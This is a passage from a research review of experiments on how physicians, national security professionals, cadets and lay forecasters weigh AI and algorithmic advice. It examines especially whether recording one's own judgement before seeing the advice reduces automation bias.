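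This is the best evidence so far that recording a judgement first can help experts use advice selectively. In Green and Chen's study, by contrast, lay people were no better at recognising the model's mistakes after making their own prediction. The researchers attribute the physicians' improvement to studying the case more thoroughly and engaging more with the AI's reasons. But they also had the physicians think aloud, which may have encouraged more careful comparison than physicians would make on a busy day.

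The other experiment was less favourable to recording a judgement first. *The Devil's Advocate* had 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnose swallowing disorders from videos. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer helped on cases of medium difficulty but could make their performance worse on difficult ones. Seeing the answer at once risked automation bias on simple cases. The researchers think that being contradicted by the AI threatens senior experts' professional identity more if they have already committed to an answer. If so, recording first could fail on the hard questions where a forecaster most needs help, particularly if colleagues can see her original number.

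### Radiologists and reading order

Radiologists can see image-reading software's findings while they examine a scan, which is called concurrent reading, or after they have finished examining it, which is called second reading. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review of AI for finding lung nodules, identified two studies that compared the two orders. Radiologists found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules with second reading, but took longer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes such comparisons as limited, with varying results.

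Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a more detailed comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag on those it scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags beside the X-ray. The other eight marked their findings first, then clicked a button to see the AI's scores and flags, and could then change their answers. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

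| | AI shown with the X-ray | Own findings recorded first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

Radiologists who recorded their judgement first were less influenced by the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The accuracy figures suggest that recording first would help only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of such findings, and this one was wrong on 6% of all findings. These estimates are rough because the groups were tiny and the differences are about the size of the margins of error.

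The radiologists who recorded their judgement first seldom changed it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and these made up about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They often spent little time looking at its output. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to say they would ask a colleague. They wanted a second opinion on 6% of the findings they marked but the AI had not flagged, compared with 11% in the other group.

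In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, physicians who had answered first made substantial use of the AI. Even the 14 who never chatted with it beyond pasting in the required text changed something in their answers. The physicians saw a written critique of each diagnosis and had to either keep or revise their response, whereas the radiologists saw scores for 33 findings, most of them absent, and could move on. The tasks differ in other ways, but what a person has to do after seeing the AI's answer probably matters as much as whether they answer first. An analyst who writes 40%, glances at the AI's 70% and submits her original number gains nothing from the advice.

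Fogliato and colleagues also found that the red flags influenced radiologists beyond the effect of the confidence scores. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once marked findings with scores just below the 60% cut-off as present 20% of the time, and findings just above it 48% of the time. For those who recorded their own judgement first, the final figures were 25% and 40%. A forecasting tool that labels everything above 60% as "likely" could create a similar jump between 59% and 61%, and recording a judgement first would probably reduce the jump but not eliminate it. The flags had little effect on findings that needed urgent treatment, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of the AI's output.

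Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have led the radiologists to trust the later ones.

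However, experts do not always defer to AI. In breast screening, two readers often examine each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of making a correct final decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human) because the AI raised more false alarms.

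### Pathologists estimating a percentage

Most of these physicians chose between diagnoses or marked findings as present or absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts instead gave a number from 0 to 100, as in a probability forecast. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown put them under time pressure on half the images.

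The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Their mean weight of advice was 0.51 overall (0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it).

Those weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ignores the direction of a change, and people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks later. Suppose an expert first says 40% and the AI says 70%. If she ignores the AI but her second estimate drifts to 30% or 50%, this version gives her a weight of 0.20 or 0.33. The ordinary version would give −0.33 or 0.33, which average to zero. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the 0.51 was drift. Time pressure may also make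 estimates more erratic, which could raise the figure without increasing reliance on the AI.

The researchers also counted errors that could affect treatment, using the 25% share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert followed the AI from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI therefore caused slightly more harmful switches than helpful ones, even though it reduced the average error. Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without time pressure). More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

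Everyone in this study estimated alone first, so it doesn't compare going before the AI with going after it. The two-week gap also differs from the usual practice, in which a forecaster can still see her own number when the AI's appears. The results on time pressure are a useful warning for forecasters on a deadline, though they come from 10-second glances at images.

### How diagnosis differs from forecasting

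A patient in one of these cases already has a disease, which a good enough reader can often identify from the description, but a central bank may not have made its decision when the analyst forecasts it. Everett and colleagues' AI could score 87% because the cases had good answers, whereas even a perfect forecaster would often have to give a probability of 60% or 70%. A physician can also find out from a test that the AI misled her about a particular patient, but the analyst can't find this out from one rate decision.

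Some advice is also easier to use in diagnosis than in forecasting. If the AI names a disease that the physician forgot, she may recognise at once that it fits the symptoms, and she can add it to her list without giving up her other ideas. The grading in Everett and colleagues' trial rewarded this by giving credit for each plausible diagnosis and for the evidence for and against it. The analyst, however, has to submit a single number. If the AI reminds her of an emergency meeting at which the bank could act, she still has to decide how many percentage points to move her forecast. If it gives only a probability, such as 70%, she can't tell from it what she forgot.

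The case descriptions also gave the physician and the AI the same complete set of facts. On a real forecasting question, the analyst may have read a speech that the AI never found, or the reverse, so she has a better reason than the physicians did to keep part of her own estimate. This difference in information also makes it harder to keep the AI's opinion independent of hers, because the notes and articles she chooses to paste in can reveal which way she is leaning even if she leaves out her 40%.

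## National security professionals and lay people given the same forecasting advice

Researchers often say that experts give algorithms too little weight, although Everett and colleagues' physicians improved a good deal with an AI's help. For expert forecasters, a common source for this claim is an experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The experiment gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 people from Mechanical Turk the same advice on the same questions. The advice was a simple average of human forecasts. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the lay people did. Among participants who were told that it came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were also less accurate than the lay people's.

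### How lay people responded to the word "algorithm"

Logg and colleagues had already run judge-advisor experiments with lay people on a range of tasks. Some participants read that the advice came from people, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both groups received the same number as advice, except in the last experiment in the table, where the advice could differ. The table gives the average weight of advice.

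| Task | Participants | "From people" | "From an algorithm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight again | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate, with the number of people behind the advice stated | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

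The researchers call this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 other researchers, recruited mostly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, read the materials for the attraction task, they predicted instead that people would give more weight to the human advice.

In the first three experiments, the advice could accurately be described as coming from either people or an algorithm, because it was an average of many people's estimates and averaging is an algorithm. In the last two, the human adviser was a single participant, who deserves less weight than an average of many. Participants in the last experiment were told this difference explicitly. One group read that the advice came from one person picked from a pool of 314, and the other that an algorithm had used all 314 people's estimates. The ideal weights are about 0.5 for the single person and nearly 1 for the algorithm.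 People gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell short of the ideal by 0.66 with the algorithm and by 0.26 with the person.

Another experiment asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would decide their bonus. The task was to rank a US state by its number of airline passengers. Given a choice between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, and given a choice between the algorithm and themselves, 66% did. They chose before seeing the facts about the state or making an estimate, and the calorie studies showed that people find it easier to use advice when they haven't already made their own estimate.

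### Four questions for professionals and the public

Logg and colleagues recruited the professionals by having a government employee share the survey with national security email lists. Most of those who replied were US government employees or contractors. Both groups answered one question about a photograph and three about future events. The scores below are on the two-sided Brier scale.

| Question | Advice | Outcome | Score of the advice |
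| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much does the man in the photograph weigh? | 163 lb | 164 lb | – |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK invoke Article 50, the formal step towards leaving the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March 2017 | 0.42 |

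The advice on the three forecasts came from Good Judgment Open. Participants read a short description of the site, then read that the number was either the average estimate of its forecasters or "the estimate from an algorithm", with no further explanation. For the photograph, the human adviser was described as "another person".

Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to either source. *Algorithm appreciation* shows the professionals' weights only in a chart, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* puts them between 0.15 and 0.30. The overall gap in weight between the two groups was moderately large, at 0.6 standard deviations. The difference in how the groups responded to the algorithm label was smaller and less certain.

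The professionals were not necessarily skilled forecasters, because Logg and colleagues recruited them for their jobs rather than for a record of accurate predictions. They reported making forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, with average ratings of 3.7 and 2.3 respectively on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day).

Everyone recorded an estimate before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show what effect that had. The professionals might have given the advice more weight if they had seen it first, or they might have discounted it just as much. In the second case, there is little overreliance for recording first to prevent. An analyst who starts at 40% and gives the advice a weight of 0.2 moves only to 51% when the AI gives a badly mistaken 95%, but also only to 46% when it gives a correct 70%. If the AI is usually good, underusing its correct advice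 is the more serious problem.

### Whether ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate

The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from people. When they thought it came from an algorithm, lay people's forecasts were more accurate, and Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they heavily discounted the advice. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the professionals took less advice.

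Over the three forecasts, the advice had an average score of 0.68. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50. Moving towards such advice helps only people whose first forecasts were wrong in particular ways, such as being far too high on Tesla. Here are the average scores of two invented forecasters at different weights of advice:

| First forecasts (Tesla, sanctions, Article 50) | Ignores advice | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 |
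| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, 50%, 40% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Following advice can help a forecaster whose first forecast was less accurate than the advice and hurt one whose first forecast was more accurate. Logg and colleagues compared final forecasts without adjusting for the accuracy of the first ones, so the lay people's lead could partly reflect differences in their first forecasts. Only about 35 professionals saw the advice under each label, human or algorithm, so chance differences in their first forecasts could matter. The professionals also discounted the advice heavily when it was labelled as human, yet they did no worse than lay people in that case, which is odd. This may partly be because lay people gave the human advice less weight than the algorithm's.

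The sanctions question shows how much the result depended on luck. If the sanctions had come three days later, they would have missed the deadline, the same advice would have averaged 0.18 instead of 0.68, and following it would have looked wise. The tournament forecasters' estimate of 12% may even have been reasonable when they made it. The significance tests indicate whether the result would probably hold with other participants, but not whether it would hold with other questions, and three questions are far too few to tell.

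### Why the professionals took less advice

The two groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals were seven years older on average, and all but three were men, compared with about half of the lay people. The professionals had a chance of winning an iPad, while the lay people could win $10. Logg and colleagues adjusted for how familiar people said they were with algorithms, but any of the other differences could have affected how much advice people took.

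The most obvious explanation for the gap between the two groups is overconfidence. Friedman's survey found that national security officials are badly overconfident, which would lead them to discount advice. But lay people are usually overconfident too, so this explains the gap only if the professionals were more overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman notes that scholars disagree about whether officials have stronger or weaker biases than the public.

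*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, suggests that overconfidence may both distort a person's first belief and make them give that belief too much weight. It also summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also overlooked the overlap between their own information and the AI's, so they could ignore predictions that differed from their judgement and still give too much weight to predictions that matched it.

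The professionals may instead have been right to trust themselves, since someone who works on sanctions may know more about them than the average tournament forecaster. Logg and colleagues chose the questions partly to test this, expecting the professionals to feel expert on sanctions and Article 50 but not on Tesla or the photograph. The professionals discounted advice on all four. Their knowledge of world politics can't justify discounting the estimate of a stranger's weight, which was nearly perfect, although nobody had told them so.

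They may also have had too little information about the adviser. An analyst whose job is to question sources might ignore an unexplained algorithm that predicts sanctions, and may have known little even about the tournament's forecasters. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had not made systematic use of prediction markets and similar platforms. One of the three main barriers was that people did not know how accurate these platforms could be. The others were bureaucratic politics and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. If professionals discounted the advice mainly because they did not know the adviser's record, showing them that record should lead them to give the advice more weight. Correcting overconfidence would probably take training or feedback on their own forecasts.

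### Doctors who gave an algorithm more weight

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* tested experts with advice from their own field and found a very different result. In the study, 157 British general practitioners (GPs) read descriptions of 20 invented patients and estimated how many out of 100 people with the same symptoms and risk factors would have bowel cancer. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, without being told its name, and answered again. Their average weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in the literature.

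The GPs began an average of 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's estimate and finished 6.4 points from it. For each extra point of initial distance, they moved about two-thirds of a point further towards the estimate, slowing only slightly at large distances. People guessing ages in Rader and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, tended to dismiss advice that was far from their own view. The GPs ignored the advice completely in 29% of responses and adopted it exactly in 27%.

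Experts don't always discount algorithms, then, but the GPs' task made the advice unusually easy to accept. The descriptions included only factors that the calculator uses, and the GPs had to estimate the same kind of figure that it produces. They could hardly have had any relevant information that the calculator lacked, so even 0.54 may have been too low. An analyst who has read a speech that an AI missed does have such information. The GPs also received £60 and had to retype their first answer to keep it, which made it less tempting to do so out of laziness.

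These results bear on two of the explanations for the professionals' behaviour. A random half of the GPs read how researchers had built the calculator and that it correctly distinguished cancer patients from others about 90% of the time. This made no significant difference to how far they moved their estimates, which counts against unfamiliarity as the main cause, although GPs may trust a medical risk calculator without an introduction. GPs who were surer of their first estimate moved less, which fits the overconfidence explanation. But the researchers measured movement in percentage points, and unsure GPs may have moved more because their first estimates were further from the calculator's.

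Changing an expert's estimate may not change what she does. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, a companion paper on the same GPs, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) report that the GPs' inclination to refer a patient for cancer investigation changed 26% of the time, and their decision switched entirely only 3% of the time.

### Later tests of the difference

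*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites Logg and colleagues' experiment as evidence that professional forecasters with domain expertise underuse algorithms, which is a stronger claim than that experiment's sample of security staff can support. The 2026 paper's own experiment gives some support to the claim that experts underuse algorithms, but its "experts" are people who rated their own financial expertise highly.

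Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Some received advice on every decision. Others received none on some decisions, chosen at random, and the researchers told them that the AI advised selectively. Self-rated experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the decisions went on, even though all of it was sound. Self-rated experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes gave none, while people who rated themselves low tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling the AI's view with their own. If so, a forecaster who has to record a judgement and then compare it with an AI's on every question may gradually stop taking the AI seriously. An organisation might do better to show her the AI's estimate only where it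 is likely to help.

Giving experience to only some participants in an experiment avoids the problem of comparing two different populations. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, had 288 people forecast share prices 30 days ahead, then see an algorithm's forecasts and revise their own. Each group knew its algorithm's average error, which was about 5% for some groups and 18% for others. Some groups first made ten practice forecasts and saw how well they had done.

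People who had practised relied less on the algorithm, whether it was better or worse than they were. A little experience can therefore produce the pattern that Logg and colleagues found in professionals, and it did not make people more selective. Those who had not practised relied on the good and bad algorithms about equally, despite knowing the error rates. Relying less was not always a mistake, because participants would have done better to ignore the bad algorithm. On average, they relied on the good one about as much as they should have.

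The lay preference for algorithms has also turned out to be less general than the early experiments suggested:

- Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, with large differences between settings.
- A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which the business school MIT Sloan summarises, found that people prefer AI where they think it more capable than humans and the task needs no personal touch, as in predicting a product's sales.
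- *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* found that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but that these preferences did not affect how far the advice moved them. Its distance from their first estimate and the adviser's confidence mattered more.
- In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert.

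The human adviser in the last of these was an expert, whereas Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary participants or tournament forecasters. Lay people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but not to a specialist. If so, forecasters choosing between a colleague's view and an AI's would show less algorithm appreciation than the first experiments imply.

Some professionals follow an AI too readily. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. Each first saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT or to talk with their peers in small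 groups, and everyone forecast again.

The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. All the executives had recorded a forecast first, but this did not stop ChatGPT from making forecasts worse. The version of ChatGPT had no live market data, so a current model might have given better advice. The result also depends on a single share, and whichever group became more optimistic would have looked worse if the price ended up lower than people expected. The experiment had no lay group and no group that saw ChatGPT's answer first, so it can't show whether executives are more influenced by AI advice than other people, or whether recording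 a forecast first reduced that influence.

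## West Point cadets and the public given the same AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public who had received the same kinds of advice on the same aircraft-identification task. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, and the researchers think the cadets' education may be the reason. The study did not test forecasting, and the cadets were students with no record as forecasters.

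### Friend or enemy

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more pictures. The first five of these showed enough to work out the answer, while in the last five one of the three features was completely hidden.

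After giving a first answer, participants read a short recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, except in about one round in nine, when they received no advice. The recommendation also said whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. The AI adviser gave no reasons and participants couldn't question it, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) calls it a chatbot.

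If a cadet correctly answers "friendly" but changes her answer after the AI says "enemy", the researchers count it as automation bias. If she wrongly answers "enemy" and keeps that answer after the AI correctly says "friendly", they count it as algorithm aversion. Aversion can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

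Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment compares two groups of people, not two orders.

The researchers also decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was wrong about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was said to be. Such advice is uninformative when a question has only two possible answers. Participants would ideally have ignored it, but they couldn't have known this from the descriptions.

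### Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

Kahn and colleagues analysed errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against what they had seen. These are the results for AI advice:

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as refusing right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
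| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. Its figure is about double the second row's because it covers only rounds with wrong advice, while the second row appears to be a share of all rounds with AI advice.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but just as reluctant to accept right advice. The second finding is doubtful. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as rounds in which cadets refused its help. A cadet could only refuse help after a wrong first answer, so the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in almost nine out of ten of those 258 rounds. Yet they got 77% of the practice pictures right. The 229 therefore almost certainly include many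 rounds in which a cadet was already right.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that exactly half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public). On those assumptions, cadets who began with the right answer gave it up for wrong advice about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the public. Cadets who began with the wrong answer accepted right advice about half the time, compared with a fifth for the public. This second estimate is fragile because it rests on about 29 changes by cadets, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would alter it a lot. If it is roughly correct, the cadets were better than the public at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice.

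The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer, so the cadets may have resisted wrong advice only because they were better at recognising aircraft. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is a crude measure of skill.

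### The adviser's description

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public changed 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively. Overall switching is about twice as high for both groups in the paper's summary tables, so the comparison between groups is more dependable than the exact rates. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, unlike in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments with lay people.

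Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning that the cadets trusted advisers about as much as the advisers deserved. The cadets did respond sensibly to the only information they had, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so relying on it more could not have made them more accurate. An analyst who trusts a forecasting model because its maker describes it as thoroughly tested could make the same mistake. To avoid it, she would need to see the model's scores on past questions like hers.

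### Knowing a little about AI

The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They scored 0.53 on a short quiz, compared with the public's 0.27, and 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, compared with 0.25. They were also more enthusiastic about the uses of AI, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

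Neither participants' AI background nor their trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for who was a cadet, so the cadets' knowledge of AI may not be what protected them. However, the analysis tested only whether following wrong advice rose or fell steadily with knowledge, and an earlier study suggests that the relationship is more complicated.

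The 702 members of the public came from that study. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected complete novices to distrust AI, people who knew a little to trust it too much and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. The idea comes from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The table shows how often their statistical model predicted that people would change an answer after AI advice:

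| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fit the theory, but these figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't measure overreliance. Horowitz and Kahn interpret novices changing 20% of their answers as aversion, but an even lower rate of 16% among the most knowledgeable as good judgement. There is better evidence from people who had done badly during practice. The share of their changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

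The curve is also uncertain at high scores. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, and nobody scored above 0.9. The 16% seems to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1. At 0.9, the published equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for complete novices.

It isn't clear whether the cadets had already moved past the most error-prone stage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. The equation puts the peak at an index value of about 0.42, almost the same as the cadets' average of 0.41, but the unadjusted data peak at around 0.2. The two papers also calculate the index slightly differently.

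Knowing more about AI may not change how often people follow it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on language models but not how much. A forecaster who understands AI well might consult it as often as anyone else and still be better at choosing when to follow it.

### Did training make the difference?

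Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the cadets' results. West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful than their peers before they arrived. The cadets were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and attended an American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and ChatGPT had appeared in between. The course director who invited them offered a small amount of course credit, so they may have taken the task more seriously than people answering a general survey. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but not for country, and they could not separate the effect of the survey year from that of being a cadet.

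Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the military, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative" of what most personnel receive. A stronger test would be to give an AI course to a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and compare the two halves on the same task.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in a study of schoolchildren, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. They gave some classes in a French middle school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that were sometimes too vague to produce a good answer. Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the vague prompts, compared with 67% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time,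 compared with 28%. They accepted good prompts about as often as the other pupils, so they seem to have been selective rather than generally suspicious. However, timetables determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

The workshop may have helped because it let pupils practise checking prompts and answers. Teaching people about their own ability seems to do less. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial made people much better at assessing their own performance, but their use of AI advice did not improve significantly. This weakens the inference, from Caplin and colleagues' results, that better-calibrated forecasters would benefit more from an AI.

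Physicians with 20 hours of AI training also did worse when the AI gave bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time when some of the advice contained planted errors and 90% of the time when none did. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the errors' effect.

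### Checking advice and discounting it

Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave little weight to advice on every question, even when it was almost perfect. The cadets seem to have been more selective. Both groups may change an answer only when they can see what was wrong with it. A cadet who learns that the AI disagrees can reconsider the shape of the tail and may realise that she misread it. But a professional who sees only a 12% chance of sanctions has nothing to check, so she would keep her own number whether the advice was good or bad.

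Military personnel in Israel showed a similar pattern. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The 2,015 participants (a figure from the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026) decided whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. That fits the idea that professionals discount what they can't check, but the experiments compared two sources, so they don't show whether participants could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

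No one has given the same people both an aircraft task and a forecasting task, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the cadets' advantage might shrink on forecasting questions, where the evidence is seldom enough to determine the answer. The harder aircraft rounds, which hid one feature, were more like forecasting, but Kahn and colleagues excluded them from their analysis of errors because participants had no reliable way to check the advice. The professionals were also older and had established careers, which may have made them more confident.

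A choice between two answers also hides smaller effects of bad advice. Suppose a cadet is 90% sure that an aircraft is friendly, and she is right. The AI identifies it as an enemy, and her confidence falls to 60%. She still answers "friendly", so the researchers record that she resisted the advice. A forecaster who made the same shift would have to submit 60%, and her one-sided Brier score would worsen from 0.01 to 0.16.

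## Professional and trained forecasters working with statistical models

The cadets had seconds to judge a picture and only a one-line description of the AI. Forecasters in tournaments and companies may work with the same statistical model for months and see how its past forecasts turned out. They usually see the model's forecast before settling on their own, so if seeing advice first leads to overreliance, it should do so here. No researcher in either setting randomly assigned people to record a judgement first. The evidence therefore shows how forecasters treat a model when they don't have to record a judgement beforehand, but not what difference recording one would have made.

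### A tournament with machine forecasts

After the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine models could improve on crowds of human forecasters. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the competing systems, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events).

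A SAGE forecaster chose a question, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi in November 2019. The page showed the question, the rules for settling it and, where data existed, a chart of past values. Some forecasters also saw a model's forecast on the chart. The sliders for entering probabilities were below this information. The standard model was ARIMA, a common statistical method that extends a series of numbers using patterns in its past values. Such a model can capture a trend in gasoline prices but can't account for a fuel tax announced yesterday.

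SAGE's designers wanted people to anchor on the model as an objective benchmark, so that they would make fewer wild guesses. Recording a judgement first is meant to prevent such anchoring. The designers also left people free to ignore the model, because a crowd's average is only useful if its members contribute different knowledge.

The competition included two large trials. For the first, in 2018, the organisers recruited unpaid volunteers through blogs, websites and other forecasting platforms. The second, in 2019, had 547 SAGE forecasters from Mechanical Turk, who earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts and could win small prizes for accuracy. They forecast real events for months and received scores, though they were not professionals.

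### Inferring the weight people gave the model

SAGE did not ask for an estimate before showing the model, so Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, inferred the weight of advice by comparison with a group that never saw the model. They had randomly assigned the volunteers to see either the chart alone or the chart with the model's forecast. They assumed that

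forecast = α × prior belief + (1 − α) × model's forecast

where α is the weight people give their own belief and 1 − α the weight they give the model. For each question and period, they took the average and spread of the chart-only group's forecasts as the prior beliefs. They then found the α that best fitted the forecasts of the people who saw the model.

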